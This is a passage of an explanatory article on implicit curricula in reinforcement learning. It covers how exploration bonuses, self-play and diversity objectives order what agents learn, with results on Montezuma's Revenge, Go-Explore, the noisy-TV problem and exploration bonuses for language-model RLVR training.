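# Implicit autocurricula in reinforcement learning: how exploration bonuses, diversity objectives and competition order what agents learn

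## What makes a curriculum implicit rather than designed?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Agents often learn easier skills on the way to a hard one, so the order of their experience matters. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks or training conditions that affects what a learner can learn next. It is designed when a person sets the sequence or an algorithm scores tasks and selects among them. An implicit curriculum arises as a by-product, with no component choosing tasks by difficulty. It can come from extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, a reward for varied behaviour, or opponents that are learning at the same time.

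### Why random trial rarely finds a long solution

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and gives the agent a number, the reward. The agent picks actions using a policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$ and is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards after step $t$ through the end of the episode, $G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return.

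In the simplest methods, the agent tries actions at random, and the algorithm makes an action more likely when reward follows it. This works if reward is common. If the task's own reward (the extrinsic reward) is sparse, meaning it appears in only a few interactions, the agent may never receive anything to learn from. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. To reach the only reward, at the far end, the agent must make N correct choices in a row between an action that moves it forward and one that drops it off the cliff and back to the start. An agent choosing at random succeeds on a given attempt with probability $(1/2)^N$, which is one in 1,048,576 for N = 20 and about one in 1.1 trillion for N = 40.

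The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has the same structure. To reach the first key, the character must get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a last ladder. Random play has a small chance of completing each part, and these chances multiply, so it earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen's remedy was a curriculum. On the cliff walk, the agent starts one step from the end, where a single correct action brings the reward. Each time it learns a step, the start moves back by one. Each state then takes on the order of N steps to learn, so the total grows as N², which for N = 20 means roughly 400 steps instead of roughly a million. For Montezuma's Revenge, they recorded one demonstration and began episodes from states near its end. The program moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of its parallel runs did as well as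 the demonstrator had on that stretch of the game. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the demonstration. This method required a recording of success and a simulator that could restart from any point in it, whereas an implicit curriculum can form without either.

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, found no consistent definition of a curriculum in the literature. They proposed a very general one, a directed graph without loops whose nodes are sets of experience samples and whose arrows specify which sets the agent trains on earlier. The most familiar case is a sequence of tasks. Quick Chess, a teaching game for children, starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board and adds pieces and space until the child is playing chess. The definition also includes a "single-task curriculum", in which all the experience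 comes from one task and only its order varies. A novelty bonus produces this kind of curriculum, if it produces one at all.

### Opponents and equilibria

A competitive game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess or Go. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success of this method in the 1990s.

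A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Every move then earns zero on average, so neither player gains by switching. The minimax theorem guarantees that a two-player zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) builds several training methods on this theorem. An equilibrium is also a stopping point for a curriculum, because neither side can gain by adapting further and therefore neither gives the other anything new to learn.

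### The argument for autocurricula

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, which they called a manifesto for multi-agent research. They start from the "problem problem", which is that an agent's abilities cannot outgrow the environments it trains in, and building more environments is slow work, much like designing video games.

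They illustrate this with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this into the real game of Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

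A player makes strategic choices, such as whether to cooperate or defect, and also needs an implementation policy, the sequence of elementary moves that carries out the choice. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best response changes too, and the other player must learn how to perform it. Learning it may make the original strategy less effective and force a further change. Leibo and colleagues call each such shift in the relative value of a policy a "challenge", and an autocurriculum is the sequence of challenges that interacting learners produce as they adapt to one another. A challenge can also be an opportunity, as when an animal drifts to an uninhabited island and can forage in ways that competition ruled out on the mainland.

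In what Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation", an agent keeps following the policy it currently rates best and still reaches states it has never seen, because the other players keep changing what that policy earns. This differs from how reinforcement learning normally treats exploration, where the agent gives up reward now by trying actions that look worse, in case they turn out better.

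An exogenous challenge comes from outside the learner, such as an opponent that discovers a new attack. Self-play relies on challenges of this sort. An endogenous challenge comes from within a group and threatens it. On a common pasture, for example, each herder may gain more from adding an animal than they lose from their share of the damage, so everyone overgrazes, and one herder's restraint is too small to help. The group can respond with rules and punishments, but enforcing them takes effort, and each member would prefer that others do it, which creates a new dilemma. Leibo and colleagues think such dilemmas can accumulate indefinitely.

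The manifesto argues from biology, economic history and earlier self-play results, and reports no new experiment. It concedes that autocurricula may not generate enough variety to solve the problem problem ("Perhaps not"), since learners can also go round in circles, learning and unlearning the same things. It suggests that people escape such cycles because human culture has a long memory. That is a hypothesis about human history, and how much of the effect a training run could reproduce remains unknown.

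A novelty bonus only changes the order in which an agent meets the problems already in its environment, while an opponent can add new ones. A bonus might lead the solitary Go player to the edge of the board sooner, but the player would still have nothing to learn beyond it.

### Where the surveys disagree

Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, define the designed, automated case. An automatic curriculum, in their definition, is a function that chooses the next task from the history of past interactions and learns to choose tasks that maximise performance on a set of target tasks. They explicitly exclude "emergent curricula, by-products of distinct mechanisms". Their example is on-policy training, where the agent learns from data generated by its current policy, so the data change as the policy improves even though nothing optimises that change.

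The same survey lists curiosity bonuses, the diversity method DIAYN and several self-play systems, including a hide-and-seek experiment, as examples of automatic curriculum learning, even though that standard would seem to exclude curiosity and self-play.

The explanation lies in what they count as a task. A task comprises states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and starting states, so anything that alters one of these alters the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form of a bonus:

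$$r_t = e_t + \eta_t\, b_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the total reward the agent receives at step $t$, $e_t$ the extrinsic reward, $b_t$ the exploration bonus, and $\eta_t$ a scaling factor that can shrink over time. The same paper notes that adding the bonus modifies the original decision process. As the agent explores, places become familiar and their bonus fades, which changes the reward function and so, formally, the task. A new opponent also changes the task, because opponents are part of the learner's environment and a new one means new transition probabilities. The tasks change along with the agent's abilities, but plain self-play and a plain novelty bonus lack the selection function in the survey's definition, which would examine the history and pick a task because it suits the learner.

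Jiang separates the two kinds of curriculum by who does the searching. In this account, intrinsic rewards induce autocurricula over informative trajectories within a single environment, and the agent itself searches for them. In the thesis's own methods, an outside teacher searches across many environments. Jiang grants that this boundary is not fixed. Go-Explore, an exploration method, resets the simulator directly to promising states, where other methods would reward the agent for finding its way back, and each of those states could be called a separate environment. One could even build a single large decision process that contains a set of environments and a control for switching between them, which would make choosing an environment just another action. This is a serious problem for any definition based on counting tasks, because the count depends on how one writes the problem down.

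### A working test

It is safer to classify a curriculum by what the system's components do. A curriculum is designed if any component measures difficulty, or a stand-in for it such as success rate or learning progress, and selects tasks on that basis. Otherwise it is implicit. A person who planned the order in advance counts as a component.

By this test, a hand-made schedule such as Quick Chess is designed because someone judged beforehand which stages were easier, even though the program measures nothing as it runs. A learning-progress teacher is designed too. Narvekar and colleagues describe one, by Matiisen and colleagues, that uses only the student's score on each task. It picks the task whose learning curve is steepest in either direction, so the student practises what it is quickly learning or quickly forgetting. Nobody wrote that order down or could have predicted it in detail, but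 it is automatic rather than implicit. A curriculum is still designed when the agent itself does the selecting, as in a robot-learning method that Narvekar and colleagues also cover, where the agent chooses its own goals and favours regions where its competence is rising fastest.

A novelty bonus is harder to classify because it involves a measurement. Typically the program counts visits to a state or tracks how badly a model predicts what happens there. The curriculum is still implicit, because the program measures familiarity rather than difficulty and doesn't assign the agent to particular states; the policy follows reward as usual. An easy room that the agent has never entered gives a larger bonus than a difficult one it has visited a thousand times. Any easy-to-hard order arises largely because agents tend to reach nearby states early in training and remote ones later.

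Self-play against the latest copy is also an implicit curriculum. The opponent improves because training the learner also improves its copy, and no part of the program checks whether the two are evenly matched. Engineers choose self-play because it supplies well-matched opponents, but their reason for choosing it doesn't add a mechanism that does the matching. Without one, the matching can fail unnoticed.

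Many of the best-known systems combine designed and implicit curricula. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a league of current and past policies. Portelas and colleagues report that it used win rates to select challenging opponents. This matchmaking was designed, but the opponents' skills arose through competition. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers with a hand-shaped exploration reward that they gradually faded out, leaving competition to drive the remaining learning, so a designed curriculum led into an implicit one. The most borderline case is an agent rewarded for setting another agent's tasks, because its reward depends directly on how difficult the other agent finds them.

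Published labels often differ from the ones this test gives. Narvekar and colleagues call self-play an implicit curriculum, but they say the same of prioritized experience replay, which replays a stored experience more often when the agent's prediction error on it is larger. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates explicit from implicit curricula by whether a clearly defined signal controls difficulty. That makes curiosity explicit and manually designed curricula implicit, the reverse of this test's results. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes its curriculum as emergent, although a prioritization mechanism picks the episodes. The researchers did not program the order, which moved toward longer episodes after about four million steps, but they built the mechanism to produce it.

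The meaning of "autocurriculum" has also broadened. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses the word for lists of maps and difficulty levels that an algorithm chooses, and Jiang uses it for the output of a teacher. This wider usage works as long as we distinguish two properties. A curriculum is an autocurriculum if the learning system generates the challenges, and it is implicit if nothing selects them by difficulty. The learning-progress teacher has only the first property, while plain self-play has both.

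Some curricula in language model training are implicit but are not autocurricula. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that models acquire simple skills in a similar order during pretraining, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. It shows that learning can progress from easier to harder problems when the training data mix them. In both cases, the supply of problems stays the same as the model learns, with no bonus, opponent or selector involved.

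## How does an exploration bonus order an agent's learning, and when does it fail?

An agent with an exploration bonus trains on the extrinsic reward plus a weighted bonus, $r_t = e_t + \eta_t\, b_t$, so the order in which it learns depends on how the program computes $b_t$. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, the bonus is

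$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus uses a square root because the agent's margin of error in estimating what happens in a state shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has visited that state. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimates are least certain.

### A frontier that moves outward

Suppose an agent starts every episode at the left end of a row of rooms, and the only extrinsic reward is far to the right. It has visited the first room 100 times, the second 25 times and the third once. The bonuses are then 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, so training makes the agent more likely to walk to the third room. After 24 more walks there, the counts are 124, 49 and 25, and the bonuses have dropped to about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.2, with the third room's still the largest. The agent has also become good at reaching that room, so its random actions more often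 take it through the next door. The fourth room's bonus is 1.0 on the first visit, and the process repeats.

Practice in reaching each room makes the next one reachable. In Salimans and Chen's method, a program moved the starting point back from the goal step by step. With a count bonus, the agent always starts in the same place, and the spot with the largest bonus moves farther from that start.

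An exploration bonus orders learning by novelty and reachability. It doesn't depend on usefulness, so a dead end earns the same bonus as an equally novel room with an exit. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that fairly quickly learned the moves leading to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. A few episodes later, it began heading in the opposite direction because the novelty rewards were there.

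### Counting when no two screens are alike

A table of visits is no help when the agent sees raw images, because the same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count is zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a "pseudo-count". They start from a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the current screen and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ visits to this screen out of $\hat n$ in total, the two probabilities would be

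$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving these two equations for the unknown count gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A screen is more familiar, and its pseudo-count higher, when seeing it again changes the model's estimate of its probability less. If one more look raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, or about one visit. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99.

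Bellemare and colleagues compared pseudo-counts with true visit counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternately waited and walked for periods of 250,000 frames. By the end, it had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero on the first crossing, rose with further crossings and stayed below the one for the start. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but they ranked the two positions correctly, and the cars' changing positions did not make every crossing look new. Those two properties were what mattered for exploration.

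With a pseudo-count bonus, the agent still explores outward from familiar states, but the density model determines how novel each state is. A room that looks like an earlier one therefore counts as partly visited before the agent has entered it.

### Bonuses based on prediction

Other methods replace the count with a prediction problem. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains three networks. The first turns each observation into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training on that task pushes the features to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error is the bonus:

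$$b_t = \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Under this bonus, the agent moves on from whatever its forward model has learned to predict. An empty corridor stops yielding a bonus after a few visits, while a room full of moving enemies yields one for longer. The agent therefore goes from predictable situations to unpredictable ones, which is not necessarily an order from easy to hard. For example, the outcome of a long jump over a pit may be easy to predict even though the jump is very hard to perform.

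Random network distillation (RND) bases its bonus on an artificial prediction problem (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers that have no meaning in themselves. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent meets, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. This difference is small for observations similar to those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

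"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) tested this on handwritten digits, training the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the lower the predictor's error on new examples of it. The error thus behaves like a count bonus, and RND should produce much the same outward order.

Ensemble disagreement trains several forward models on the same experience and uses the variance of their predictions, $\mathrm{Var}_i[f_i(s_t, a_t)]$, as the bonus. The predictions are similar for transitions that are common in that experience and differ for rare ones, so the agent moves towards parts of the environment where it has collected little data.

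A learning-progress bonus rewards improvement in a model's predictions. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the model's prediction error on some event and $\varepsilon_{n+1}$ is its error after learning from a new piece of experience, the bonus is $\varepsilon_n - \varepsilon_{n+1}$. The bonus is zero for events that the model already predicts perfectly and for events that it cannot learn to predict. The agent therefore spends its time on events that the model is currently learning to predict, which comes closer to an easy-to-hard order than any of the other bonuses here. By the working test in the previous section, the curriculum is only just implicit, because the program measures a stand-in for difficulty but doesn't use it to select tasks.

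Counts and progress are mathematically related. Information gain, a common measure of learning progress, is the amount by which an observation changes a model's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a broad class of density models it is at most $1/\hat N$. After 100 visits, information gain is therefore at most 0.01, while the square-root bonus is 0.1. Kolter and Ng had earlier proved that a bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

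### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Before these bonuses, many agents explored with the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action they currently rated best. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent, scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge with this rule after 200 million frames. With a pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

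RND raised the average further, using far more data. Burda and colleagues trained for 1.97 billion frames on six games where reward is sparse. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without any bonus, with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and with RND. The final mean scores were:

| Game | No bonus | Forward-prediction bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
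| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the best run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. These agents still found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. Their scores rose for a while because agents need keys to unlock the doors to new rooms, and collecting keys earns points. The scores later fell because an agent without extrinsic reward has no reason to repeat an interaction once it is familiar.

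Burda and colleagues describe the fading rewards as "stepping-stones to nearby novel states". The data, which consist of scores and room counts, fit that description. A rising room count shows that the agent is reaching more of the map, but the game's layout largely fixes the order, because the agent must pass through near rooms to reach far ones. The count doesn't show when the agent acquired each skill, or whether earlier skills helped with later ones.

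The same game also has a problem that a novelty bonus does not solve. The first level contains four keys and six doors, and each key can open only one door. The last two doors block the room that completes the level, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors shut, even though opening those would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the RND agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

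### Curiosity with no score at all

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with forward-prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, because avoiding death is enough to score well in some games. Agents using ICM-style features collected more game points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a random, untrained network did so in 70%.

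In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, which gives the agent a bonus. Losing all the lives resets the wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. So the agent keeps the ball in play and scores points as a by-product.

In Super Mario Bros., agents trained with 2,048 parallel copies of the game reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned something like walking. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the farthest room, agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time.

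Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches score because game designers arrange their games so that new things appear as the player gets better. If so, part of the curriculum was already in the environment. In Mario, for example, Nintendo's designers put the levels in order, and the bonus rewarded the agent for moving through them. Curious agents did worse than random ones in two of the Atari games where the score had little to do with novelty or where the agent explored poorly.

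In the study, agents trained by curiosity on Mario's first level learned the second faster than agents starting from scratch. Transfer to the third level, which has a different colour scheme, was weaker, and agents using random features showed none there. This is evidence that what an agent learns on one level can help on another, although the researchers chose the sequence of levels.

### The noisy television

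A prediction-error bonus relies on errors shrinking with practice. Consider an agent watching a coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. A count bonus falls to 0.25 after 16 visits and keeps falling, but the prediction-error bonus for the coin stays at 0.25. Once everything else within reach gives a smaller bonus, the agent keeps watching the coin and stops exploring new states.

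Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television showing static. Schmidhuber encountered it in the early 1990s. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The problem can also appear in environments without a television. Atari researchers often add "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward-prediction bonus oscillated between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the prediction error never went away. This agent scored 400 in the table above, well below PPO with no bonus.

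Each remedy removes the irreducible part of the error in a different way:

- With ensemble disagreement, all the models eventually predict 0.5 for the coin, so their variance goes to zero.
- With learning progress, the error is 0.25 both before and after another flip, so the difference is zero.
- *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes estimating how much of the error is unavoidable noise and subtracting it.
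- RND asks the predictor for a fixed function of what is on the screen, so there is nothing random about the correct answer.

RND works for the coin, where there are only two pictures to learn. It works less well for a television that keeps showing new pictures, because each one is unfamiliar to the predictor. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. The television produced RND's largest bonuses. Adding a memory, so that the bonus depended on how new the surprise was, reduced the distraction but didn't end it. Of the agents with an intrinsic reward, only the modified one beat plain PPO, by 0.9 to 0.85.

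Learning progress is the more direct answer, but earlier versions needed a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) compares a model's current error with the error expected from its previous version, and reports that this scales to noisy Atari games and a 3D maze. Its bonus did consistently well with and without noise, while other intrinsic rewards did worse when the environment was random. Because these tests measure exploration and score, they show that the method keeps the agent away from noise, but not that the agent learns skills in a better order.

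### Bonuses that run out too soon

A bonus that fades properly can also fail because the agent loses track of areas it hasn't finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*, where they describe intrinsic reward as "a consumable resource". They imagine an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonus there, then wanders by chance into the east maze, finds plenty of novelty and explores it completely. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds a large bonus, but the path to it no longer gives any, and the network has probably forgotten the route.

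They also describe derailment, in which the agent has a target but fails to reach it. Most agents explore by adding random actions to their current policy, and these actions also disrupt the journey to the frontier. If a place is 100 exact moves away and each move has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one that spoils the attempt, the agent arrives in $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. As the frontier moves farther away, the agent reaches it less often.

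Go-Explore deals with both by storing the frontier explicitly. It keeps an archive of places it has reached and the best known way to reach each one, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for those that look promising, for instance because the agent has rarely visited them or because they recently led somewhere new.
2. Return to it without any random actions, most simply by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
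3. Explore from there, typically with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

To keep the archive small, the program groups similar screens into "cells". In the first version, it shrank each frame to an 11-by-8 greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and frames that looked the same after shrinking shared a cell. Every cell always has some chance of being selected, so the halfway point of the west maze remains available however long the agent spends in the east.

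*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean score of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method under comparable rules. On Pitfall!, where no earlier method had scored under those rules, the mean was 6,954. When the cells also contained information such as the room number and the keys in hand, the Montezuma's Revenge score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

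A robot experiment isolates what Go-Explore's archive and return step contribute. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only for success. Go-Explore soon found solutions for all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus over the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, so it could not get to most of the remaining cells.

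Restoring a saved state is impossible outside a simulator, and researchers have disagreed about whether it is a fair solution. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore built a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen cell. With the more informative cells, it scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. During the exploration step, this version used random actions or the trained policy with equal probability. The policy discovered over four times as many new cells as random actions did, and its advantage grew during training as it learned generally useful skills, such as crossing a particular kind of obstacle. This is better evidence of a curriculum than the number of rooms reached, because it shows that earlier learning made later discoveries easier.

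Go-Explore combines an implicit curriculum with a designed one. Its archive grows by novelty, without a measure of difficulty. The routes it finds are brittle sequences of actions, so the simulator-based version turns them into a reliable policy with a modified form of Salimans and Chen's backward curriculum, which tracks the agent's success.

### Little benefit on most Atari games

Much of the evidence for exploration bonuses comes from one game. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested how well that evidence generalises. They trained the same agent, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses (ICM, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count) for 200 million frames per game. For comparison, they also ran ε-greedy exploration and Noisy Networks, which add noise to the network's weights without changing the reward.

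On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped a great deal. RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, so the newer RND had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts. On six other games with a reputation for hard exploration, the bonuses and ε-greedy did not visibly differ, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others, and they did not help more on the hard-exploration games.

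Bellemare and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2016. Adding their bonus to A3C, another learning algorithm, cut the number of games on which it failed to learn from 15 to 10 out of 60. The difference probably comes from the underlying agent. Researchers had labelled games as hard to explore because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them, but Rainbow can handle several of them without a bonus. The later comparison also left out the extra techniques that Burda and colleagues combined with RND, so it tests only the bonus.

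Ali Taïga and colleagues tried two remedies. Retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games improved results on those games but hardly anywhere else, and training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games. Noisy Networks gave the most consistent gains across the whole set of games, but did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge.

An exploration bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Where points are plentiful, an agent that pursues novelty can lose points without learning anything it needed. It makes sense to use bonuses only on tasks where ordinary exploration finds no reward, or to keep them out of the final policy's training, as Go-Explore does by exploring first and training the final policy afterwards.

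### A comparison in small grid worlds

*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compares a count bonus, ICM, a reward for random behaviour and the skill-diversity method DIAYN in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it receives extrinsic reward only at the goal. When the agent received a compact code for each nearby square, the count bonus gave the best returns on every task, including a large version of DoorKey that PPO alone struggled to solve.

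The ranking changed when the agent saw images instead. The program then had to compress each image into a short code before counting it, and the codes left out important details, such as the state of the door. The count bonus did badly on most tasks, and the reward for random behaviour, which needs no measure of novelty, did slightly better. In an empty room, the count bonus made no clear difference. Agents first found the goal after about 18,000 frames with it and 15,000 without, a gap well within the variation between runs.

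Finding a reward also differed from learning to return to it. In DoorKey, agents rewarded for random behaviour first reached the goal sooner than agents with ICM, but took longer to reach it a third time.

DoorKey requires every successful agent to learn to fetch the key before opening the door, whichever exploration bonus it uses. Kayal and colleagues measured returns, coverage, policy randomness and time to reward. They found that a count bonus widens coverage and speeds up success in small worlds, but their results don't show whether different bonuses teach skills in different orders.

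### Exploration bonuses for language models

Language models face a similar problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the common algorithm GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns credit according to how its score compares with the others in its group. If all the answers are wrong, their scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) says that the policy can improve only on trajectories it has already sampled. Training can make this worse because the model's answers quickly become more alike. *LAD* (2026) describes several attempts to counter this early loss of variety, and notes that many methods based on novelty or disagreement need compute-intensive extra models.

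Researchers have adapted most of the bonuses above to this setting. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists RND, rewards for randomness in the model's choices, a bonus based on final answers that works like a visit count, and novelty scores computed from the meaning of a response or from the model's internal activity.

It is less clear that such a bonus would produce a curriculum. In a row of rooms, reaching the third room puts the agent next to the fourth, but in RLVR every problem starts from its own prompt, so finding an unusual solution to one problem helps the model solve another only if the training changes a skill that both require. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes novelty rewards, which steer a model towards underexplored solutions, from curriculum learning, which controls the difficulty of the problems and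 where the model starts.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tested adding an RND bonus directly to the reward. The model's solutions became more diverse, but its scores on general-knowledge benchmarks fell below those of the model before training. The paper proposes training two models instead. An explorer receives the bonus and searches aggressively for unfamiliar solutions. A filter discards its failed attempts, and a student model learns from the rest without receiving the bonus. Go-Explore similarly separates exploration from training a reliable policy. The student reportedly gains the explorer's discoveries without the drop in benchmark scores, but this benefit is wider coverage rather than an ordering of skills.

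*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) changes how training divides credit among answers, without changing the reward. Normally, equally correct answers receive equal credit, so most of the total goes to solutions the model already produces often. The method adjusts each answer's share according to how improbable it was and how often the model solves that problem. This raised both accuracy and coverage, the range of problems the model can solve given many tries. The result concerns which solutions remain available after training, not the order in which the model found them.

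The bonus in *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) comes closer to learning progress. It favours responses with more potential for improvement, and the model receives a written description of the behaviours that earn reward. Unlike a pure novelty bonus, it takes usefulness into account, but someone has to write down what a good answer should contain.

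## Can rewarding diversity produce useful intermediate skills?

An exploration bonus trains a single policy, which can lose its old behaviour as it moves on to new places. A diversity objective keeps a set of behaviours and favours those that differ from the others. The hope is that some will be stepping stones, meaning skills or solutions that make a later, harder one reachable, whether or not they looked useful at the time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which extends the idea to training environments, describes stepping stones as waypoints that are not known in advance and may not look more and more like the final solution. If that is right, a search should keep anything that differs from what it already has.

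### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a Chinese finger trap to illustrate how a reward can point a search the wrong way. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, so you have to push them together first to get out. A reward for getting closer to the goal would penalise that first move. Lehman and Stanley call such a reward deceptive.

Their alternative, novelty search, is an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the higher-scoring ones with random changes (mutations), and repeat this many times. In novelty search, the score measures only how far a candidate's behaviour is from behaviours the search has already produced:

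$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

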